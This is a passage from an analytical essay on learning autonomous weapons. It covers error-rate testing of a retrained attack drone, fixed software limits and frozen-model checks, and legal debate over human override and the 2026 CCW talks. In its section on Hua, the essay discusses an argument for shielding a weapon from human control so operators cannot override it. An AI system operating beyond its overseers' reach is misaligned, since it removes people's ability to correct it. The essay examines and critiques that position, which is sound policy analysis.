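Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound, calculated with a shortcut called the rule of three. To bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000, the testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if the drone makes one mistake.

At 100 scorable encounters a day, 3,000 trials take 30 days. An encounter is scorable only if somebody establishes what the vehicle was, which often doesn't happen after an attack. A model that changes every day has only 100 trials per version, so the bound on its error rate stays near 3 per cent. The drone's true error rate may be much lower, but 100 trials cannot show that. A version that fails on 2 per cent of trucks still has a 13 per cent chance of getting through 100 trials without a mistake.

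There is less data on the people most at risk. In the example, one civilian truck in ten has a canvas cover, so 100 encounters include only about ten such trucks.

| Time a version stays unchanged | Clean trials, all civilian trucks | Upper bound on failure rate | Clean trials, canvas-covered trucks | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 3.0% | 10 | 26% |
| 7 days | 700 | 0.43% | 70 | 4.2% |
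| 30 days | 3,000 | 0.10% | 300 | 1.0% |

The shortcut is too rough for ten trials, so the table uses the exact formula. A version with the original 15 per cent error rate on canvas-covered trucks would have about a one in five chance of passing ten trials on them. To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for these trucks alone, testers would need 3,000 trials, or 300 days of encounters.

All these figures assume independent trials. Testers may learn little more from a convoy of ten identical trucks in the same light than from one truck, so 100 encounters could provide only as much information as 20 or 30 independent ones.

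A fleet can collect evidence faster if its drones all run the same version of the model. Thirty drones with the same weights could produce 3,000 trials in a day. If the drones learn in situ, their weights soon differ, and testers can no longer simply pool the results. This favours retraining at a central site and releasing one version to every drone, even if each drone could learn faster alone.

### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

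The calculation treats each version as an unknown system, although most updates leave much of a model's behaviour intact. Testers can use that. Whenever the new version fails on a truck, either the old version failed on it too or the two versions gave different answers. It follows that

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

Suppose the old version passed 3,000 clean trials, which puts its failure rate below 0.1 per cent. The testers then run both versions on 30,000 stored encounters with civilian trucks and find no disagreement. By the same rule of three, the rate of disagreement is below 0.01 per cent, so the new version's failure rate is below about 0.11 per cent. Because this result combines two 95 per cent bounds, the testers can have only 90 per cent confidence in it. The comparison takes computer time, but nobody has to check the drone's answers one by one.

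An update meant to stop the drone boxing canvas-covered trucks should make the new version disagree with the old one on some pictures. People can concentrate on those pictures and check whether the new version is right. If the two versions differ on 300 of the 30,000 encounters, a small team could look at all 300 in an afternoon. They might find 280 canvas-covered trucks that the new version correctly ignores and 20 livestock lorries that it now boxes.

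But the allowance for disagreement accumulates. After 30 daily updates, each with a bound of 0.01 per cent, the limit on the failure rate has risen from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, and the testers need to run a new set of full trials. They also have to measure how similarly the versions behave. Wood and Hamilton warn that small changes to the data or training process can shift a model's behaviour significantly, so an update with only 50 new pictures may not be minor.

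Much of this work can run automatically. In a regression test, software reruns old cases to check that an update has not broken something that worked before. Testers could keep a library of every kind of civilian vehicle the drone has misidentified and block any version that misidentifies one of them. The test would show within hours of retraining whether an old error had returned, but not how the version handles a vehicle missing from the library, such as a truck with a new type of cover.

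A test library also becomes less useful as developers reuse it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeatedly tuning a model for a narrow setting can fit it to its validation tests and make it perform worse elsewhere, even in environments it was trained on. A bad version can also pass by chance. If developers submit 20 bad versions, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Testers can reduce both problems by keeping some pictures secret from the developers and adding new ones from recent flights.

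### Fixed limits around a learning model

Designers can also let the model change but surround it with fixed software that limits the system to behaviour people have allowed, can predict and can recover from. In 2018 the Office of the Secretary of Defense recommended this for the most adaptive systems, for which it judged traditional testing insufficient.

On the attack drone, the model would propose an attack and the outer layer would check it. The layer might block any attack outside the approved area, after a set hour or within 300 metres of a mapped house. After two attacks by a new version, it might also stop the drone fleet until a person has looked at the results. Because the layer stays the same when the model changes, testers can examine it thoroughly once and rely on that work through many versions. The two-attack limit caps the harm a bad update can do before someone notices.

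But the outer layer, like runtime verification, can enforce only rules it can check without relying on the model. It cannot check whether a truck is civilian unless it has another way of recognising civilian trucks. A canvas-covered truck on an open road, inside the approved area and with a score of 0.91, passes every check even if it is civilian.

A stronger design would use the last approved model as part of the outer layer. The drone would carry a frozen copy of that model alongside the learning model, and attack only when both scored a vehicle above 0.80. Learning could then prevent an attack on a given vehicle but never cause one that the frozen model would have ruled out, so the design would allow change only in the direction Boothby permits. If the learning model came to recognise the hauliers' trucks, the drone could stop attacking them without waiting for a new approval. If it wrongly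 learned to score livestock lorries above the threshold, the frozen model could still block the attack.

The guarantee applies to each encounter, not to the whole flight, because a drone that spares one truck stays in the air and meets others. The design also prevents the drone from learning to recognise new targets. If the enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the frozen model no longer recognises them, the drone will ignore the tanks however well the learning model has adapted. The force then has to approve a new frozen model before the drone can attack those tanks, and the testers have to start counting again.

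## The case for reliable performance instead of supervision

The law of armed conflict protects civilians from the effects of attacks. Some lawyers conclude that it does not require anyone to supervise a weapon during an attack if testing and review could establish beforehand that the weapon would comply with the law. Hua argues that an operator's power to intervene may even cause civilian deaths.

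The United States has taken a related position in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, reports that the US delegation called "meaningful human control" ambiguous and saw the key issue as whether machines help carry out what commanders and operators intend.

### Reasonably predictable compliance

In 2017 Alan Schuller, a Marine Corps officer at the US Naval War College, proposed judging these weapons by their predictability. He argued that if people can reasonably predict that a weapon will comply with international humanitarian law, the law requires no further human contact with it before it attacks. Otherwise they must not use it, because anyone who fields a weapon with unpredictable effects has, in Schuller's terms, "functionally delegated" the decision to kill, which the law forbids.

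In Just Security's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Decision to Kill*, Schuller imagines an uncrewed submarine that may attack enemy warships after months without human contact, during which it learns to identify them more accurately. Schuller compares it to an anti-tank mine, which can also lie in place for a long time before exploding. The law does not treat such a mine as indiscriminate in itself, and a mine that learned to recognise tanks better might comply with the law better. The legal question is whether people can predict which targets, or which class of targets, the weapon will attack. They don't need to predict the submarine's route, which its owners would want to be unpredictable to the enemy.

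Schuller's *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* (2019) applies the test to two more imaginary weapons. One is a submarine that hunts other submarines. It combines radio signals, sounds and movements into a percentage certainty that a contact is an enemy submarine, and attacks only above a cutoff that people have set. Fixed rules could stop it from attacking in a harbour or near an unidentified vessel. Schuller thinks this weapon could comply, largely because there are few civilians at that depth. Supervision would also make the submarine noisier and easier to find, because it would have to communicate. The drone in the truck example also uses a score and a cutoff, but it flies over a district full of civilian vehicles, where a wrong score is much more likely to kill a civilian.

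Schuller's other weapon, "Surrender Bot", is a robot that enters enemy-held buildings ahead of soldiers. It carries a laser and keeps learning during the fighting how to make the enemy surrender. It might learn to wound one soldier so that the screams persuade the rest. The law prohibits unnecessary suffering, but programmers would have to express that limit in numbers, and lawyers cannot agree on where it lies even in simple cases. Schuller considers allowing the robot only to kill instantly or wait. That would make it predictable but remove most of the adaptability that made it useful.

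### Hua's case against the override

Hua accepts Schuller's test as a minimum and asks what happens when a person can interfere with a weapon that performs better than they do. Hua compares such a weapon to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and found strong moves that human players had not considered. A future weapon might similarly choose a target that looks wrong to its operator but would lead to less civilian harm.

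In Hua's example, a weapon plans to strike target X, which would cause ten civilian casualties. The operator overrides it and chooses target Y, which seems more clearly lawful because the situation resembles a familiar one, although some details differ. Hua concludes that the duty of constant care would require shielding the weapon from human control. This follows only if striking Y causes more than ten casualties. The printed figure is "less than ten", which appears to be an error, given the rest of the argument. Hua goes further than Margulies, whose dynamic diligence always keeps an override available.

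Hua calls the operator's mistake "reverse automation bias". The operator trusts the machine too little and rejects a good decision because it is counterintuitive. Hua therefore wants developers to test weapons with different operators in each battlefield scenario, varying the terrain, the weather and the number and location of civilians. For the drone, testers could show the same 200 encounters to several operators, count the false boxes they accept and the correct boxes they reject, and compare the results with those of the drone alone. Such a trial might justify removing the override, but it might also show that most operators prevent more harm than they cause.

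A weapon's accuracy rate alone would not show whether it needs human oversight, because some errors do more harm than others. *Filling the Empty Box*, an article from the European Society of International Law, warns that learned systems can make counterintuitive and potentially catastrophic mistakes that a person would easily detect. Suppose an operator overrides 100 surprising decisions. In 80 cases the weapon was right, and each override adds two civilian casualties, for a total of 160. In the other 20 the weapon was badly wrong, and each override prevents ten civilian casualties, for a total of 200. The overrides therefore prevent a net 40 casualties, even though the weapon was usually right.

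### Optimal predictability

Schuller chose "reasonable" predictability because lawyers already know how to apply that standard. A lower standard would let operators blame faulty computers for violations, and Schuller considers a higher one unattainable because software and battle are so complex. Hua would add a duty to exceed reasonable predictability wherever feasible and calls the combined standard "(feasible) optimal predictability, but at least reasonable predictability".

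This addition rests on the legal meaning of "feasible". The law requires soldiers to take only practicable precautions, partly because someone under fire cannot compare every possible target. A computer may be able to, so more precautions would become feasible and the law could require more. Hua suggests programming the weapon to multiply each outcome's probability by its value and choose the action with the highest total. If two strikes both pass Schuller's test, the weapon would have to choose the one more likely to comply. Hua expects the extra programming to cost very little.

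But the weapon would calculate those probabilities from its own classifications. Suppose the drone can attack either a canvas-covered vehicle with two people inside or a fuel store of equal military value, where it estimates one civilian casualty. It scores the vehicle 0.91 as an army transport. If it treats the score as a probability, it calculates 2 × 0.09 = 0.18 expected civilian casualties and attacks the vehicle. If nine in ten such vehicles in the farming district are civilian, the correct figure is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, and the fuel store was the better target. An operator who recognised the vehicle as civilian would be right to override the drone, even though it optimised exactly as programmed.

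### Certification instead of control

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, doubts that people can exercise real control in the last moments of an attack. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she recalls that in April 1994 two American fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller in contact with the fighters did not know this.

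In Cummings's other case, which involves a fixed target, a satellite-guided American bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. By Cummings's account, it killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and a review failed to catch the error. The pilot on such a mission doesn't choose the target and has little time to question it while flying the aircraft and watching for missiles. Cummings concludes that the most meaningful human decision comes earlier, when officials approve the target.

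Cummings therefore proposes "meaningful human certification" at two points. Before an attack, a senior decision-maker certifies that the target is legitimate and states under what conditions. At the design stage, developers and armed forces have to prove that the weapon can identify and engage such targets better than people can. Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets. The missile compares the ground with stored images and uses no machine learning.

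The embassy case shows why checks before an attack matter, but also that they can fail, since the review that failed was itself a form of certification. Cummings accepts that officials make such mistakes but replies that it is at least clear who is accountable. Clear accountability helps an investigation afterwards, but it would not have protected the people in the embassy. Someone who knew Belgrade and saw the bomb's target in time might have been able to help them.

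Cummings wants to keep people involved in some attacks. In 2019 Cummings judged that vision systems based on machine learning failed the design standard and that people still had to identify moving targets. One such system had misidentified a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine when they appeared in unusual positions. This judgment applies to the models of 2019, and newer ones need their own tests. Cummings would also end American manufacturers' protection from liability when their weapons cause accidents on the battlefield.

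### Limits set before launch

Even a certified weapon can be dangerous in the wrong place. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can exercise meaningful control by choosing where, when and against what a weapon operates, even if nobody can reach it after launch. Wood objects to any definition that requires direct control over each attack, because it would rule out anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades. People need to set the rules (the "policy loop") but don't need to be involved when the weapon applies them (the "firing loop").

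Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users could keep it away from construction sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines. They could also choose which sensors must agree before it attacks and set it to switch off after an hour. When the weapon destroys a tank, it does what its users wanted, so Wood calls it "will-extending". If it hits a bulldozer, the users took a known risk and remain responsible. Wood compares them to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing, knowing that civilians might be inside.

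On this view, a person who approves every strike may have less control than one who only sets limits. An analyst who defers to a decision-support system's recommendations has "offloaded" the decision to it, even though the analyst still gives final approval.

Wood's argument depends on how well users know their weapon. The drone's commander had no reason to keep it out of the farming district until someone noticed that it confused canvas-covered trucks with army transports.

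Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes putting such limits in an "advance control directive" that a commander signs before deployment. The idea comes from medicine, where patients record in advance which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. To prepare a directive for the drone, the commander would work through simulated missions with lawyers and technical experts. The simulations would slow down fast engagements and speed up slow ones so that people could follow them.

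The directive could specify the permitted missions, the terrain and weather, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for what, and what the drone must record for later review. During the mission, the drone would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive. Devitt adds that a commander who signs without the relevant facts cannot properly take responsibility, just as a patient given misleading information cannot properly consent.

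### Predicting a weapon that keeps changing

*Banning Autonomous Weapons* argues that even the most advanced computer scientists cannot foresee the decisions of a learning weapon. Schuller can reply that the test concerns the weapon's effects. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Testers may likewise know that a model that does not change wrongly draws a box around fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian trucks, without knowing which ones.

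That reply is much weaker for a model that learns in use, because the model changes before testers can run enough trials to establish a low error rate. Schuller's submarine and mine, which both learn, avoid this problem only because Schuller assumes that learning makes them more accurate. If the submarine learned from its own unconfirmed identifications, it could become less accurate over those months, and nobody would know.

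Wood's argument covers only weapons whose program people ultimately control, which Wood says rules out systems capable of in situ learning. It therefore supports using a retrained drone whose model stays frozen during the mission, but not one that keeps learning in the air.

Supporters could answer that designers can restrict what a weapon learns until its effects are predictable again. But as Surrender Bot shows, these restrictions may remove the military reason for letting it learn. SIPRI (2023) reports common agreement that a weapon may be hard to use lawfully if its user cannot reasonably predict its effects. Governments still disagree about whether unpredictability justifies banning particular designs, because several states argue that the answer often depends on the context.

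### The evidence for better performance

The case against the override also depends on unsupervised weapons outperforming supervised ones, which Hua presents as a future possibility. Hua says that learning weapons may comply as well or better without human control, or may need it, and wants each case judged separately.

AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence that such weapons will arrive. Go has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and every game ends with a clear result the program can learn from. A drone sees part of a road through a camera while an enemy tries to deceive it. After an attack, it may never receive reliable information about who was in the vehicle. Without that information, it cannot learn to spare civilians the way AlphaGo Zero learned to win.

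Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, replies to critics that a ban based on speculation could prevent uses that would spare civilians. Cummings adds that these weapons should be compared with real people, who make mistakes like those of 1994, and that if a weapon proved better than they are, armed forces would be obliged to use it. These are good reasons to keep testing, but they do not justify removing the override from a weapon that nobody has yet compared with a supervised one. Cummings puts the burden of proof on manufacturers and armed forces.

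### When circumstances change after launch

Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. Much evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to achieve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes rapidly and few conversations can cover every possibility. Devitt replies that machines, unlike people, can be restricted to a small set of functions and do not change their minds about what the commander authorised. But this also means that in a situation the planners did not anticipate, the weapon will keep following instructions that no longer fit. Comparing sensor data with the directive helps only if the planners set the weapon to check for the relevant change.

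Wood replies that circumstances can change even between the firing of a bullet and its impact, and nobody concludes that the soldier has no control over the rifle. The risk depends heavily on time, however. Suppose civilian trucks enter an area at random, on average once every four hours. The chance that at least one arrives within T hours is

1 − e^(−T/4)

For a shell that takes a minute to land, this is about 0.4 per cent. It rises to 22 per cent for a drone that searches for an hour and 78 per cent for one that searches for six hours. Wood accepts that precautions must become more extensive as the distance in time and space grows, and recommends narrow limits on both. Keeping missions short makes the comparison with a bullet more convincing, but it rules out weapons such as Schuller's submarine, which is valuable because it can operate alone for months.

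Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp take a middle position in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*. They think a weapon can lawfully attack without a person in the loop, but that states should build in a way for people to step back in when something unforeseen happens. Their example is a Soviet officer during the Cold War who declined to report an incoming missile strike, although the computers rated the warning as highly reliable. The warning was false, and his decision may have prevented a nuclear war.

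Jensen and Sharp would also penalise people who override a weapon without justification and so cause a worse result. This might discourage the overrides that Hua fears. But Jensen and Sharp also expect operators to hesitate because they distrust their own judgement when it conflicts with the machine's, and the threat of punishment could make them hesitate longer. An operator who is fairly sure that the vehicle under the canvas is a civilian truck would then have another reason to let the attack continue.

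## The case for human judgement in every attack

Suppose an attack drone mistakenly destroys a haulier's canvas-covered truck, killing the driver. Investigators find the mistake, and within a week every drone has a retrained model that ignores such trucks. This makes other drivers safer but comes too late for the one who died. Some lawyers, philosophers and campaigners therefore conclude that correcting a weapon over time cannot replace a person's judgement about each attack. They would prohibit weapons that rule out such judgement, however quickly their makers can retrain them.

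### Meaningful human control over individual attacks

In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 began calling for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) credits the group with putting human control at the centre of the debate. The paper also explains why many states took more interest in the idea than in a ban. People can understand the idea without technical knowledge, it is vague enough for governments that disagree to discuss, and it let them postpone deciding what counts as an autonomous weapon. Britain's Ministry of Defence had reserved the term for machines that understand "higher level intent", which no existing weapon does, while the American definition arguably covers landmines.

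The vagueness that helped diplomats gave designers little guidance. Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 tried to be more specific in a 2016 briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They argue that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, is not in control. Control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and a user with accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the place. A person must act while that information is still current and be able to intervene in time, and someone must be accountable for the result.

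Roff and Moyes apply these conditions to each attack. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and they infer that its drafters wanted people to judge each attack individually. A general order from headquarters to destroy the enemy's transport would not be enough. A weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person has legally assessed and ordered the new attack. If the drone destroys an army transport beside a bridge and then finds another vehicle six kilometres away, it has to wait for a person to assess and order the second attack.

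The law does not define in practical terms where one attack ends and another begins. An attack can involve several uses of force against several objects. Six vehicles in one convoy could plausibly be the target of a single attack, but this is less plausible for six vehicles parked in six villages. Roff and Moyes fear that autonomous weapons will broaden the meaning of "attack" until one decision covers a whole campaign, and they want the control requirement to prevent this.

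Their inference about the drafters is disputable because Schuller reads the same body of law as requiring only predictable compliance. Their practical argument is stronger. The wider the area and the longer the mission, the less a commander knows about what the weapon will meet. Wood would let a weapon make several attacks within narrow limits. Roff and Moyes would allow this only if the strikes together formed one attack that a person had judged.

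### Control that varies with the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single level of control for every weapon. They argue that, whatever the weapon, people must still be able to act as a fail-safe when it goes wrong and must be accountable for what it does. Decisions about life and death must also stay with people, because a machine is not a moral agent.

Existing weapons show why the use matters as much as the technology. Israel's Harpy NG can circle over an area for up to nine hours, searching for enemy radars and attacking them without further human involvement. Its sensors are poor at telling targets from other objects, and civilians may come into view during those hours. Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS also select and engage targets by themselves, but they shoot at incoming weapons, and no government has challenged their autonomy in international talks.

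Amoroso and Tamburrini would therefore make strict control the default. States could relax it only by international agreement, for a specified weapon and use, and only if they agreed that people could still fill all the roles. Margulies would instead judge the value of human input case by case. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that nobody knows enough about how these weapons will behave, but they see that as a reason to keep people involved until states agree otherwise.

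Retraining complicates such exceptions. If states agreed to relax control over a drone because of how one version performed, the agreement might no longer suit the version installed a month later, and they could hardly renegotiate it every week. An exception would last longer if it specified a narrow use, such as shooting down rockets above a military base, and required a new review when the software changed.

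### What a person contributes

The international lawyers Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argued in 2025 that human choice would still matter even if machines followed the rules of war better than people do. One reason may be that the law forbids some attacks but rarely obliges anyone to carry out an attack it permits. Suppose the drone correctly identifies an army transport driving away from the front, and the operator sees a dozen unarmed recruits in the back. They are probably lawful targets, but the operator may still decide that killing them would achieve too little. A drone programmed to attack every lawful target within its limits would not make that choice.

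Designers could add a rule about recruits, but they could not list in advance every reason a person might have for holding back. Human choice also brings in anger and fear, which is partly why Margulies doubts its value. These can do more harm when the operator can pick a different target, as in Hua's example, than when the operator can only refuse attacks, because refusing cannot add a victim to those the drone has proposed.

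The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that working with fast targeting systems erodes an operator's capacity for moral judgement. Such judgement takes time and practice, and a system built for speed offers little of either. An operator who sees vehicles as boxes with scores may come to treat choosing targets as a technical task, and to measure good work by how quickly they clear the boxes.

If Schwarz is right, requiring approval is not enough, and the rule must also limit the pace of work and ensure that operators have information beyond the picture and the score. An operator who reviews 40 boxes an hour has 90 seconds for each, but one who reviews 400 has nine seconds and may approve every attack without judging any of them. The effect Schwarz describes would build up over months or years, so a short experiment that counts correct approvals could miss it.

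### Why later retraining comes too late

The precautions in Article 57 apply to the attack under way, so improving the model afterwards does not fulfil the duty owed to the people that attack endangers. More people can also be at risk before a correction than the speed of retraining suggests.

Suppose engineers recognise a pattern once investigators have confirmed three wrongful attacks on canvas-covered trucks. If investigators manage to establish what the drone hit in only half of such cases, the drone will on average have attacked

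3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 trucks

before anyone starts work on a new version. Cutting retraining from six months to a day protects drivers who would have died during those months, but does nothing for the first six. If an operator had to judge every attack, each mistake the operator caught would provide a labelled picture for retraining without anyone being harmed.

Supporters of continuous supervision can again compare the drone to a soldier: when a soldier is retrained after a mistake, few people object that the retraining came too late for the victims. Opponents can reply that somebody looked at the truck and judged it before the soldier fired. Such judgements may have saved other drivers whom nobody counted, but that is an empirical claim, and it depends on how carefully operators look. It may also matter in itself that a person, rather than a machine, decides whether someone is killed. Someone who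 cares only about minimising deaths will reject this second reason, and no test of the drone could settle that disagreement.

### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules but does not demand a new human decision before every strike. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. Treaty rules would limit other autonomous weapons by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale. These limits are close to Wood's idea of control through limits set before launch.

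Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that the ban would cover weapons whose operators cannot predict the outcome of using force, either by design or during use. A drone that learns in flight would be an obvious candidate for the ban. The ICRC warns that AI makes autonomous weapons less predictable, particularly when the same input can produce different outputs. A retrained drone whose weights stay fixed during the mission is more likely to be allowed, provided that testers have measured how it responds to the vehicles it will encounter.

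In August the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also asked states to limit autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. The restriction would help when an object's use changes, as in the paper's example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. It would do little about a model that mistakes a civilian truck for an army transport, because army transports would probably remain permitted targets.

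The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of violations, such as attacks on civilians or on fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Correcting a weapon's model of what soldiers look like would not solve this, because a soldier who surrenders may look much the same as they did a moment earlier.

### What the draft treaty text contains

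Governments discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December draft, would prohibit the use of such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. States should also ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", including by limiting how many engagements a weapon may undertake autonomously. The draft would thus permit a weapon to engage targets more than once without a new human decision, which Roff and Moyes would allow only within a single attack.

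States should ensure that a weapon that changes in use cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Mission parameters are most naturally read as operating settings. A drone could keep those settings unchanged while new weights led it to classify canvas-covered civilian trucks as army transports. Read literally, the clause on machine learning would not cover that case, though the requirement that people can anticipate the weapon's effects might. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, records unease about the word "significantly" and AI systems that receive continuous updates.

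Under a separate clause, states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Retraining on pictures of civilian trucks could qualify, even if the settings stayed the same. States should also take measures to prevent and reduce bias "as much as possible", including bias in data sets, and do the same for automation bias. Neither clause sets a limit, so a force that had made a reasonable effort to do better could comply and still field a drone that wrongly boxes 15 per cent of canvas-covered trucks.

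Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the draft requires human control but does not clearly prohibit weapons that inherently lack it. It also regretted that the draft no longer required a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Similar language was back in the draft by July, according to the ICRC.

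The experts adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026, after bargaining until the last evening. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the 3 September session, shows the chair dropping a paragraph on manufacturing. Some delegations refused the word "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Armenia welcomed the fact that safeguards on bias had stayed in the text.

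EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the agreed definition depends on what a system can do, so a drone that can attack by itself seems to meet it even when an operator approves each strike. In the United Nations transcript of a meeting a few hours before adoption, the chair distinguishes a particular formation that personnel have identified from a category within which the system finds its own targets. Under that distinction, sending the drone after "army transports" in the farming district counts as autonomous, but sending it after one convoy that an officer has picked out apparently may not.

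### The review conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the convention's review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 in Geneva, would make this text the basis for negotiations. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one.

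The conference ran into Saturday 21 November and ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked the mandate under the consensus rule. Instead, the expert group will draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

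Russia objects that existing law already applies in full. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, Russia sees no convincing case for further restrictions and expects these weapons to reduce harm. It accepts the importance of human control but wants each state to choose its form. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Turkey joined the September consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

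The American complaint that "meaningful human control" is ambiguous has some merit. Roff and Moyes cannot say exactly where an attack ends, and armed forces will interpret "context-appropriate" control differently. But letting each state choose its own form of control would make the standard less clear. The claim that existing law is sufficient has the same problem. If a state may treat six hours of searching as a single attack, it can promise to take precautions in every attack and still have nobody look at any of the trucks. Turkey, like the United States, is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so Articles 36 and 57 do not bind it as treaty law, although many lawyers regard much of Article 57 as customary law that binds every state.

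### Weapons that must fire within seconds

Some defensive systems must fire too quickly for a person to approve each shot. A rocket-propelled grenade fired at a vehicle from 100 metres away at 200 metres per second hits it in half a second. If 20 rockets approach a base within 30 seconds, an operator has a second and a half for each. Requiring a person to approve every shot would leave the vehicle's crew and the people on the base unprotected.

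Supporters of human judgement can avoid this result. Roff and Moyes accept that a system may act faster than people can, provided that another system, a process or a person can intervene in time. Supporters could also treat the response to one barrage as a single action that a commander judges when switching the defence on. That works for an evening when the commander expects rockets. If the system stays on for three months, the commander has approved its response to barrages nobody has yet seen, and the position becomes hard to distinguish from Wood's.

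Amoroso and Tamburrini's answer is clearer because they would let states openly exempt such systems. An incoming rocket has nobody aboard and no civilian use, so a wrong decision about one is less likely to kill someone than a wrong decision about a truck. But their exception needs an international agreement, and the November conference postponed even deciding whether any agreement will be binding. Turkey has said on record that it reads the September text as allowing autonomous self-protection within limits that a person has authorised.

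Speed alone would be a poor test for exceptions, since manufacturers can make almost any weapon fast. In defence, the enemy decides how much time there is to respond, but a force that sends an attack drone over a farming district usually chooses its own pace, and a truck on a long road will probably still be there a minute later. A jammed radio link is a harder case. If the link fails after a pilot has locked a VGI-9 drone onto a target, a person has already judged that attack. If it fails earlier, this view requires the drone to leave without attacking, even if the vehicle below is an army transport.

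Exempting defensive systems from the requirement for human judgement in every attack would not justify letting them learn without supervision. A system that shoots down drones may detect a crop-spraying aircraft, which also flies low and slowly but has a pilot. If the system changed its model between attacks and began to classify such aircraft as drones, its operators would have only seconds to notice the error.

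## Can operators recognise a wrong output in time?

If the system mistakes a crop-spraying aircraft for a drone, a supervisor can save the pilot only by noticing the error before the missile launches. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for catching an error: the error must be detectable, the overseer must be able to identify it, and the available intervention must work.

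An operator looking at a box around a canvas-covered truck can stop a mistaken strike only if the picture is sharp enough to tell a haulier's truck from an army transport, the operator knows what local hauliers drive, and the veto reaches the drone before it dives. If any of these conditions fails, the operator is responsible for preventing harm but cannot prevent it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates this illusion of control.

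### Experiments on deferring to a machine

Even people who have judged correctly often change their minds when a machine disagrees. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw eight pictures of possible targets, each for less than a second, with a symbol marking friend or enemy. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to decide from memory whether it showed a friend or an enemy and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer. The robot's responses were random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong.

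When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the laboratory experiment reversed their identification in about 58 per cent of cases, and the 423 people in the online experiment did so in about 67 per cent. Correct answers fell from roughly 70 per cent before the advice to roughly 50 per cent after it, no better than chance. Whether the robot looked human made little difference.

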